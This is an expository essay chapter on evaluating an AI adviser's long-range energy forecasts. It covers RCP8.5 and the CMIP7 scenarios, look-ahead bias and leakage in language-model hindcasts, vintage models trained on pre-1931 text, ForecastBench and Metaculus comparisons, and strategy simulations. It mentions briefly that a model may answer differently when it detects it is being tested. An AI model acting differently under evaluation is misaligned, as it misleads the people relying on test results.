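In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, which describes the next set of scenarios for climate models. They write that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, call plausibility a subjective judgement, and give no probabilities. According to Hausfather (2026) in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the world emits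 about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100 in the new high scenario, compared with about 7,600 billion in SSP5-8.5.

Critics regard this as a late admission. Michael Liebreich, an energy analyst, argues in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* (2026) that the scenario was always wildly implausible and that scientists, journalists and activists promoted it heavily. Pielke points out that the IEA had already reduced its coal projections a year before RCP8.5 appeared, and calls the scenario's continued use a scandal. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), he adds that the new project also found SSP3-7.0, another high scenario, implausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues name only SSP5-8.5 in their sentence, though emissions in the new high scenario are lower than in either SSP5-8.5 or SSP3-7.0.

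Defenders reply that RCP8.5 was never a forecast. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that it had always been a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". In *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), Hausfather, Peters and Forster say that the scenario's developers chose it from around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. They blame poor communication between energy modellers and climate scientists for its later reputation as "business as usual".

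The defence is fair to the people who built the scenario, because they did not claim it would happen, but it doesn't cover people who used it as the expected future. An economist who calculates the benefits of a sea wall under RCP8.5 alone, and presents the result as what the wall will save, has made a forecast that a reviewer can score. A reviewer of the electricity plan should ask whether the adviser took the plan's demand figures or fuel prices from a published scenario, and how likely the adviser thinks that scenario is.

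The two sides also disagree about how much credit climate policy deserves. Expected warming in 2100 is about 1.7°C lower in the new medium scenario than under RCP8.5. Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute about 0.7°C of this to progress in policy and technology, because the average no-policy scenario had about 3.5°C of warming and the medium one has 2.8°C. But they admit nobody can know how much the world would have warmed without that progress. If modellers expected too much coal in all their no-policy scenarios, the true figure is below 0.7°C.

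### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 Donella Meadows and colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*, which used the World3 computer model to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution until 2100. In its "standard run", growth continued into the twenty-first century and then collapsed.

Graham Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality*, compared three of the book's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared four scenarios from a later version of the model with more recent data. This time two other scenarios fitted best. One assumes twice the natural resources and ends in collapse from pollution, and the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline.

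The data can't yet show that collapse is coming, though people sometimes cite these comparisons as evidence that it is. The scenarios all begin with decades of growth, and Herrington found that the differences between them were often still small. A model can therefore match fifty years of growth and still be wrong about what ends it. The two scenarios that fitted best also lead to very different futures, just as two versions of an energy model can reproduce past demand and give different forecasts for 2055. The informative test will come in the years when the scenarios diverge, and a reviewer should identify those years before crediting any projection for a good fit.

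### Advice that changes its own outcome

Meadows and colleagues wanted governments to prevent the collapse that the standard run projected. If governments had done so, the projection would have been wrong because they acted on it. Energy scenarios have the same problem. Pielke notes that the IEA's scenarios can influence the futures they project, since governments and investors read them.

Influence can also make bad advice look good. Suppose the government accepts the reactor plan and stops buying batteries. Local firms never gain experience installing them, and in 2035 storage still costs $200 per kilowatt-hour in that country. The adviser's forecast is correct, but only because the government followed the advice. Comparing that price with prices in countries that kept buying batteries would reveal this.

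That check becomes weaker if many governments consult the same AI system. One country's order for ten reactors will hardly affect the world market. If twenty countries receive the same recommendation and order two hundred in total, builders may run short of skilled workers and raise their prices, or they may get more efficient with practice and lower them. An adviser that calculates the cost for each country separately would miss both effects, so the reviewer should ask how many other governments the adviser assumed would build reactors.

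A warning can prompt action that prevents the harm, so it needs to state what it assumes about that action. Suppose an adviser gives a 90 per cent chance of power shortages by 2035, the government builds new power lines in response, and no shortages follow. Scored as a plain forecast, the warning gets a poor Brier score of 0.81. If the adviser had written "90 per cent if the government builds no new lines", the warning would not be scored, because the government did build them. The condition must be recorded beforehand, or an adviser could excuse any false alarm by saying that people had acted on it. An unscored warning doesn't count in the adviser's favour either, because nobody saw what would have happened without the new lines.

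### Scoring the inputs and the model separately

The climate comparisons suggest a working rule for other projections. Where the true inputs are available, evaluators can run the model with them and score the resulting projection, then score the original input assumptions separately.

Suppose the builders of the adviser's electricity model published a projection of storage costs in 2015. They started from $400 per kilowatt-hour and assumed that the cost would fall by 20 per cent each time the world's storage capacity doubled. They expected two doublings by 2025, which gave a cost of $256. Capacity actually doubled five times, and the cost fell to $130. With five doublings their equation gives $131, so almost all of the error came from underestimating the growth in capacity.

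The reviewer needs both results. A government that had relied on the projection in 2015 would have planned for a cost of $256, so the original error shows how far such advice could mislead a buyer. The corrected result suggests that the equation may be worth keeping with a better forecast of capacity. However, it may also make the equation look more accurate than it is, because cheap batteries encourage people to install more of them. The true capacity therefore already contains some information about the cost that the equation is supposed to predict.

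The reviewer should decide which quantities count as inputs before looking at the errors. Otherwise a defender of the model can correct only the inputs that made it look bad and leave any that hid a fault, as the low forcing did in Mitchell's projection. The adviser also has to record the inputs when it gives the advice. Hausfather and colleagues could include only early papers that had reported their carbon dioxide levels, and had to read some of the forcing figures off old graphs. The electricity plan should list the wages, steel prices and number of orders assumed in its cost of $8 billion per reactor. A reviewer in 2040 could then tell whether an error in that cost came from the model or from a wrong input, such as the price of steel.

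## Testing a language model on a past it has not read about

A tester can make an energy model forecast from 1996 by fitting it only to earlier data. This is harder with an AI adviser built on a language model, because its training text already describes what happened next. If the reviewer of the electricity plan asks the adviser what it would have recommended in 1990, the answer will draw on 36 years of reports about reactor overruns, the Fukushima accident and falling solar prices. A shrewd answer could come from good judgement or from memory. Look-ahead bias is the false appearance of skill in a hindcast that uses information from after the supposed forecast date.

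Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that once a model has been trained on the outcomes, nobody can tell from its answers whether it used judgement or memory, because every answer is consistent with both. Signs of memorisation also set only a lower limit on what the model has stored. If a reviewer finds that it can reproduce one old electricity price, it may have stored others too.

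### Telling a model to forget

Some testers tell the model to ignore everything after a chosen date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine models with 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. The answers to 201 of the questions came out before any of the models' training cutoffs, so every model had probably read them. The other 276 answers came out after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and compared their Brier scores on the two sets. The scores would have been about equal if the instruction had worked, but it removed only 48 per cent of the gap.

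The instruction removed 91 per cent of the gap on business questions but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models are worse at suppressing knowledge of events that got heavy news coverage, which would include most big decisions about national energy policy.

The later questions might have been harder. To check this, the researchers looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before the training cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well (0.23 and 0.21) on questions that neither had seen. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but the gap is hard to explain by question difficulty.

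Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal whether it is using later knowledge. About 98 per cent of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events. Models trained to reason made slightly fewer such references than the others but had a larger gap (0.097 compared with 0.067). *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) also found limits to instructions to ignore later knowledge, and Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that these instructions fail especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. A model told to stop at 1990 might never mention Fukushima and still rate the political risk of reactors higher than most people did at the time.

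### Questions settled after training ended

A cleaner test uses only events from after the model's training cutoff. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built one from 216 resolved questions on the prediction market Polymarket. They set a forecast date for each question and assembled a fixed archive of about 18.3 million posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit, dated January 2024 to January 2026. When the model searches the archive, the database returns only documents written before the forecast date. The model then gives a probability, and the researchers score it against the outcome and compare it with the market price on that date. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) describes a similar system that excludes articles published after the forecast date.

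Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models that Ye and colleagues tested, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. The benefit is probably overstated, because before the test the researchers kept only markets for which the archive strongly supported the outcome that actually occurred. A forecaster working in real time can't exclude questions on which the available evidence is thin or misleading.

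The fixed archive avoids a problem with ordinary search engines, whose date limits often let later information through. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to before October 2024. They found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. This can happen because website owners update old pages without changing the date, and because sidebars show current news.

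Even correctly dated results can leak information, because a modern search engine ranks old pages using what people later found important. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 put the city's Institute of Virology near the top. HINDCAST may have a milder form of this problem, since it ranks posts with a language model published in 2025. Paleka and colleagues suggest a simple word-matching search or an older ranking model, though either may find worse documents.

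Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. Developers publish them to warn users about stale answers, not to support experiments. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it then correctly dated a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. It may have guessed the date, because newspapers had already discussed a visit. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) leaves at least 31 days between the stated cutoff and the questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months, or starting from the model's release date.

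A question can also reveal its own answer. Suppose a forecasting site asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester puts the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can be known in 2025 only if it is no. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published test and 10 per cent in another. They recommend using a question only if the tester could already have confirmed any of its possible answers.

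None of these precautions lengthens the forecast horizon. Ye and colleagues set their main forecast date one day before each market closed, and their archive covers only 25 months. Such a test can't look further ahead than the time since the model's training ended, so nobody could give a model trained up to 2026 a thirty-year test of this kind before 2056. Accuracy may start to decline long before then. Dai et al. found in *Are LLMs Prescient?* that models did worse on questions about daily news as their training data aged, even with search. But Paleka and colleagues criticise those questions because simple classifiers could answer more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no ones from clues in the wording.

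### Models trained one year at a time

Researchers can test longer-range forecasts without waiting by training new models on text that stops at an earlier date. ChronoGPT is a family of small language models, each with about 1.55 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model's text stops at the end of a different year, from 1999 to 2024. To get a forecast from March 2008, a tester uses the model whose text ends in December 2007. A tester could use the oldest model to make forecasts from the start of 2000 and check them against what has happened in the nearly 27 years since. That is close to the 29 years of the electricity plan, but researchers have mostly used these models for much shorter forecasts, such as the next day's share returns.

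They also help measure what other models remember. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave language models the date of each quarter from 2000 to 2024 and asked whether American economic growth had been above 2 per cent. It used AUC to measure how well each model ranked quarters of strong growth above quarters of weak growth. Guessing should give an AUC of 0.5.

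Some models scored as high as 0.64 even though their training text ended before most of the quarters in the test. The top score came from the ChronoGPT model whose training text ends in 2011. That text may have covered the earlier quarters, but the model still scored 0.60 on those from 2012 onwards. A model can beat 0.5 without any information about the outcomes if, for example, it tends to answer "above" for later dates and strong growth happened to be more common in later years.

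A score of 0.62 from a modern model therefore doesn't show that it remembers the outcomes. Arunkumar and colleagues instead put the same questions to modern models and to ChronoGPT models that had never seen the outcomes. Six of the seven modern models did better, which is good evidence of memory. When the researchers compared the modern models with the 2024 ChronoGPT model, which had also read about the whole period, none of the differences remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The test therefore can't show whether larger models remember more than small ones.

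### Models from before 1931

The researcher Owain Evans introduced the term "vintage" for language models trained only on text written before a chosen date. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans gives 2019 and 200 AD as possible dates.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books. A group of economic historians trained Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with training data cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

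| Design | Where the training text ends | Longest horizon possible in December 2026 | Main tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent questions with a dated archive (HINDCAST) | Shortly before the questions | About 2 years | Market outcomes one day ahead |
| Yearly models (ChronoGPT) | Each year-end from 1999 to 2024 | Nearly 27 years | Next-day share returns, economic growth in the current quarter |
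| Vintage models (talkie, TypewriterLM, Ranke-4B) | Between 1913 and 1946 | 80 to 113 years | Surprise at later events, recall of events |

Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature were to talkie. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, most of all for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines. For vintage models, surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while for a modern model it stayed fairly flat across three centuries.

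### Why surprise is not a forecast

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text given what came before, and multiplying these gives the probability P of a whole sentence. Surprise in bits per byte is −log₂P divided by the length of the sentence in bytes. A 100-byte sentence with a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, or about one in 10³⁶. This is the chance that the model would produce exactly those words. The event they describe could still be nearly certain, because many other sentences could describe it.

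Surprise also depends on how the event is described. An unfamiliar name or a modern turn of phrase raises it. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that some modern models did worse than random guessing when scored by the probability they gave to possible answers. This was apparently because they gave correct answers written in an old style a lower probability than wrong answers in a modern one. Luo and colleagues also included the year in the text they scored. A model trained on text up to 1913 has rarely seen "1969" in print, so part of its surprise may come from the number.

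Both tests of surprise used only events that happened. To measure discrimination, a tester would also need talkie's ratings of events that people in 1930 might have expected but that never occurred. The levelling off after the 1960s might mean that talkie could not predict events that far ahead, or that its surprise at new vocabulary had reached a limit.

The answers talkie gives to direct questions are no easier to score. One answer, reported in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, was that no second world war was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". This was followed by a warning that a conflict between China and Japan, or between Italy and Yugoslavia, could set off a conflagration at any moment. Because the answer included no probability, a grader could count it as a failure or as a fairly good warning.

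### How later information gets into an old model

An early version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a program to filter out documents with signs of later text, but it missed some. Later text can get into the training data when libraries record wrong dates or publishers add new introductions and footnotes to old books.

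*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) shows how much work it takes to check a historical corpus properly for later material. Kocur collected Polish texts published up to 1918 and searched them for later vocabulary, modern publishing marks and later years. Many apparent leaks were false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in a 1914 newspaper, and a 1908 document mentioned 1968 because a loan was due to run until then. A separate check of the documents' sources found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions, none of which the catalogue dates had flagged.

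After all this, Kocur estimates that 0.04 to 0.38 per cent of the text is still too recent because of translations and late works in one of the two sources. Even the lower share would be about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) in a collection the size of talkie's.

Training a vintage model to hold a conversation exposes it to more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers during training and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the 7-billion version wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues limited the risk for TypewriterLM by building its example answers from old documents, using only words in the source passage plus a short list of common ones. They still used Claude to write the first thousand instructions, which people then checked. Yakura and colleagues argue that the cutoff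 has to hold in the system people use, so testing the original model is not enough.

### Whether a leak always improves the score

Later information can also make forecasts worse. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on share returns, with a separate version for each year. For a January 2010 forecast, they compared the version trained up to 2009 with versions trained up to 2010, 2011 and 2012, and gave each the same past returns. For the American market, the later versions had larger errors in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four forecast horizons of up to a year. An investor who used them would have been worse off by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of return a year. When the researchers instead used models trained on returns from around the world, the typical effect on forecasts for the American market was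 a slight improvement.

Chen and colleagues suggest that relationships learned from later periods may fit earlier markets less well. Their models used only numbers, whereas a language model may have read a sentence stating what happened. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of DatedGPT, a family of yearly language models, in which versions whose training data covered the outcomes predicted returns better. In their own test of economic growth forecasts, any advantage from later text was too small to detect.

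Leaked later information could raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, so a tester can't correct for look-ahead bias by subtracting a standard amount. As Chen and colleagues point out, a bad result does not make the test valid. The only safe remedies are to keep later information out or to drop the questions it affects.

### How to run a thirty-year test

Nobody appears to have published a test that scores a language model's explicit probabilities for events decades after its training text ends. Levine and colleagues say they are still developing ways to measure how forecasts worsen at longer horizons, and Luo and colleagues leave forecasting tests for future work. But the parts for such a test already exist. It could start with a model like talkie at the end of 1930 and score the probabilities it gives to claims about 1960.

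The tester first needs questions that someone could have asked in 1930. A person writing them today will think of television and atomic bombs, and a model asked "Will any country use a uranium bomb by 1960?" can infer from the question that such a bomb might be possible. It is safer to take the questions from newspapers, parliamentary debates and official reports of the late 1920s, using a fixed rule such as picking every tenth disagreement about the future. A second person then gives each question a date, a measure and a source, without looking up the answer.

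| Claim | Baseline forecast | Risk of a leak in talkie |
|---|---|---|
| The 1960 census will count more than 160 million Americans | Past population growth, with a range based on how much it varied | Low |
| Water power will supply a larger share of American electricity in 1960 than in 1930 | How the share changed over earlier decades | Low |
| India will be independent by 1960 | How often colonies became independent in earlier thirty-year periods | Moderate, because texts about the United Nations may mention it |
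| Britain and Germany will be at war at some time between 1931 and 1960 | How often great powers fought in earlier thirty-year periods | High, because talkie has details of the Second World War |

Next, the tester has to get probabilities from a model that may not be able to follow a request for them. Arunkumar and colleagues asked questions with two one-word answers and measured how likely the model was to produce each word next. If talkie gives "yes" a probability of 3 per cent and "no" 1 per cent, the odds are three to one, or a 75 per cent chance of yes. But the model may give "yes" a higher probability whatever the question. Arunkumar and colleagues measured such biases by replacing the document in the prompt with "N/A", and a tester could replace the question in the same way. If talkie still favours "yes" by two to one, dividing the original odds by two gives 1.5 to one, or 60 per cent.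 The tester should also try several wordings, including one in which "no" means that the event happens.

Asking the same question about 1935, 1940, 1950 and 1960 would show how quickly accuracy declines. It is best to test the original model as well as the conversational version, because modern systems did not help grade the original's answers.

The baselines should use only information available in 1930. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model with the actual frequency of events in each group of questions, to see whether the model gets any information from the question itself. Nobody in 1930 knew those frequencies, so the tester should also report how well two other baselines score, one that always predicts "no change" and one that uses the frequencies from before 1931. Forecasts published in 1930 would be another good comparison, but talkie may have been trained on them,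 so it could match them by copying.

Before any scoring, the tester checks for leakage by asking about things nobody could have predicted in 1930, such as the names of later presidents, and drops every topic on which the model does better than guesswork. Models without the outcomes in their training text should answer the same questions to show what guesswork scores, which may not be 0.5. Ranke-4B could provide a second check because its versions have different cutoffs. If scores on events of the early 1940s jump only in versions trained on text from those years, memory is the likely cause. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, which has the same design but was trained on text from the modern web. If talkie and its twin give similar answers about unforeseeable details, later text has probably leaked into talkie.

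### One history and a weak model

The Second World War affected populations, borders, power stations and prices, so errors on the claims will be related, and 200 claims would provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. A single history can also reward reckless forecasts. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who bets on one outcome of an election and makes every other forecast fit it. Similarly, if a war has an even chance of happening and a hundred claims will come true only if it does, a forecaster who knows this answers 50 per cent each time and scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who assumes war and answers 90 per cent scores 0.01 if it comes and 0.81 if it does not, an average of 0.41, which is worse. But the test includes only the history in which war came, so the reckless forecaster gets the better score. Models with cutoffs in 1913, 1946 and 1999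 would cover three separate periods, though the last is slightly short of thirty years and the models differ in size and training text.

The larger difficulty is that a vintage model is far less capable than the adviser. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic*, the two versions of talkie scored 20 and 23, while the current models Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 94 and 98. Yakura and colleagues kept their participants' conversations with talkie structured partly because it loses coherence in long ones. Part of the cause is that machines transcribe old print poorly. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. They estimate that they could gather enough old text to train a model about as capable as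 the original ChatGPT, but such a model would still be far behind the systems governments can consult in 2026.

A result from talkie, good or bad, would therefore not show how well the adviser forecasts. The test would be more informative if researchers ran it on vintage models of several sizes. If larger models beat the baselines by a wider margin at thirty years, that would be some reason to expect skill from a modern adviser. If size helped at five years but not at thirty, the reviewer should be sceptical of confident claims about 2055. Either way, a model may answer differently when it detects that it is being tested. The test would also not score the choice between plans.

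For now, the reviewer of the electricity plan can test the adviser itself only on recent questions. For claims that will be settled in 2055, the record of human forecasters remains the better starting point. The reviewer should give no weight to any claim by the supplier that its current model "foresaw" cheap solar power when told to imagine it was 1995.

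## Checks that can be made on the day the advice is given

The reviewer of the electricity plan cannot run a thirty-year test of the adviser, but can collect some evidence within days or weeks. The reviewer can look up how well the adviser forecasts events a few months ahead, test it on a simulated decision, compare its answers with one another, and ask other people or AI systems to judge the plan.

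### Short-term forecasting records

ForecastBench is a public test in which AI systems give probabilities for future events. It compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some questions, such as whether an economic figure will rise, come from databases. Others come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events. The systems submit their forecasts before anyone knows the answers, so look-ahead bias can't inflate the scores.

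According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions, where looking up data helps less. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

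The superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, and AI systems now answer different ones. To compare the forecasters with the AI systems, ForecastBench adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions. The adjusted scale runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and an uninformed guess scores 50 per cent, according to the research group Epoch AI. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

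Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has published further objections. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that developers now know the question types and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters answered without preparation and had little time for each question. A participant quoted in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that, because new systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. If each entry independently had a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of twenty would pass would be 88 per cent. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but these objections are reasonable.

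The forecasting site Metaculus avoids most of these problems by giving people and AI systems the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap easily explained by luck (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August a bot was in first place in a separate Metaculus contest and bots held five of the top ten places. On this evidence, the best AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as the best people.

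The AI giving the advice may not have the same record. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the choice of system matters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. A general-purpose model that writes an energy plan may do none of this. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that such models are about six months behind the specialised systems. The reviewer should ask for the record of the exact system that produced the plan, or test that system on new questions.

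The tests also leave out conditional forecasts, the kind that matters most to a government. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and a new benchmark was months away.

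Even a correct conditional forecast may not show the effect of a choice. For example, countries that build reactors may also have cheaper loans, which would lower the cost of any power system. Alexander suggests asking an AI system for many conditional forecasts that vary only the decision and hold interest rates and other background facts fixed. At least one company does something like this, but no study has measured how well it works.

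### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether the adviser forecasts better than a baseline. Both answer the same questions, and the reviewer subtracts one Brier score from the other on each question. If d is the true average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences, the number of independent questions required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

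The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. To detect a difference of 0.02 when s is 0.2, the reviewer needs 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.0004, or 784 questions. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes 3,136 questions.

These numbers are realistic. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares two versions of Claude Opus on about 1,500 questions. The newer version was worse by 0.009, a statistically significant difference. A difference of 0.004 between two versions of Claude Sonnet, on fewer questions, was not significant. The Opus result implies that s was below about 0.2. For forecasters who reason less alike than two versions of one model, s would probably be larger, and comparing them would then take more questions.

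Small samples also make it easier to call two forecasters "indistinguishable". The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions is based on 57 resolved questions. Even in a direct comparison where s is 0.2, 57 questions would reliably reveal only a difference of about 0.07 or more, which is larger than most of the differences between good forecasters.

The reviewer needs more questions if some of them are related. If they come in groups of ten, with each group about one event, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises from 784 to 784 × (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 1,490. Few reviewers will find that many recent questions about energy. They can use questions on other subjects, but a model's accuracy may vary by subject. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, geopolitics was the best subject for one version of Claude Opus (0.102) and the worst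 for another (0.229). There were only 34 geopolitics questions, so this difference is uncertain.

### Predicting experiments

Experiments offer another quick test, which is closer to the government's problem because experiments measure the effect of an action. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology describes a study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and published in *Nature* in 2026. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate people's responses to each version of the survey, then calculated the effect from the simulated answers.

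GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, reports a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for experiments that were unpublished when the model's training ended, so memorization can't explain the result. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, and it did less well on a second collection of 15 very large studies.

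*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of experiment. AI systems proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs, and five models predicted how much each change would improve or worsen the program's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49).

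Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes, because an actual change of 2 standard deviations corresponded to a prediction of about 1.2. But any forecaster with incomplete information should make predictions that vary less than the results. A reviewer learns more from how large the actual change was when the model predicted a large one. The published figures imply that the actual change rose by only about 0.8 units for each extra unit Opus 5.5 predicted (0.49 divided by 0.61, the slope of the fitted line). On that reading, a user should shrink the model's predictions a little, as with GPT-4's predictions of survey results.

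This evidence could help with parts of the electricity plan, such as what households would say they'd do if the tariff rose. But it covers experiments that finish quickly, and a survey can't show whether people will still accept higher bills after ten years of paying them.

### From months to decades

Nobody has shown that an AI system with a good forecasting record over months also forecasts well over decades. There is some reason to expect it, since checking how often similar events have happened and avoiding overconfidence should help at any range. But Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

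Short-term and long-term questions about the same quantity can require different knowledge. An adviser could look up today's price of storage and predict well whether it will be below $160 per kilowatt-hour next quarter, because the answer depends mostly on that price. The same adviser might know nothing useful about whether it will be below $160 in 2035, which depends on how fast costs fall and how many batteries the world builds.

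Short-term accuracy may do little to show whose long-term forecasts to trust. A 2022 tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about nuclear war, pandemics and other long-term threats, and the two groups disagreed about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The groups were about equally accurate on these, so their short-term scores gave readers no reason to trust one group over the other.

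Good general forecasters can also fail in a field that is changing fast. Alexander notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one.

Training may widen the gap between short-term and long-term skill. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 forecasting questions and rewarded it according to the actual outcomes. Its Brier score on a separate set of Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179. But developers can't wait years for answers, so the training questions resolved within days or weeks, and the model got no practice at judging consequences decades away, as a government would ask it to do.

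The reviewer can at least measure how accuracy declines with time by scoring the adviser on questions about events one week, one month, six months and a year ahead. Extending that trend to 2055 means extrapolating to 29 times the longest period tested. Tetlock and colleagues' 25-year study suggests measuring the decline separately for each subject, since error grew about 2.5 times faster on questions about borders than on questions about nuclear proliferation.

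### Simulated strategy

Business schools use computer simulations to teach students to commit money, live with the results and decide again, which a forecasting test doesn't require of an adviser. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) gave one of these simulations, Back Bay Battery, to 34 language models. The player runs a battery company for eight rounds and divides its research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80 per cent of revenue at the start, and a new one. Allen and McDonald disguised the names in case the models had read about the exercise. They scored each model on total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology, and compared the scores with those of 249 MBA students.

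Models improved until early 2025, when several beat the students' average. OpenAI's small o3-mini did best. The later GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below both the earlier models and the students. They made high profits but put too much money into the established technology. This tendency should worry a government, since an adviser that had it would neglect investments that take decades to pay off. The newer models were better at mathematics and programming, so a reviewer should not infer good strategy from progress in those fields. Models released in 2026 may do better or worse, so the reviewer would have to run the test on the actual adviser.

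The score depends on the game's rules, and a simulator is itself a model that needs validating. Clayton Christensen, who helped design Back Bay Battery, was known for the theory that established companies invest too little in new technologies. A player who shares that theory will do well in the game whether or not it holds in a given industry. The choice of scores matters too, since the newer models would have looked better if Allen and McDonald had counted only profit.

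A reviewer who builds a simulated electricity system faces the same difficulty. If storage costs fall slowly in the simulation, an adviser that recommends reactors will score best, which shows only that its assumptions match the simulator's. The reviewer can learn more by running the adviser in several simulated countries with different conditions. In one country, storage might cost $100 and reactors run far over budget, while in another, reactors are cheap and there is little sun. An adviser that recommends reactors in every country is not responding to the evidence, and the reviewer can discover this without a realistic simulator.

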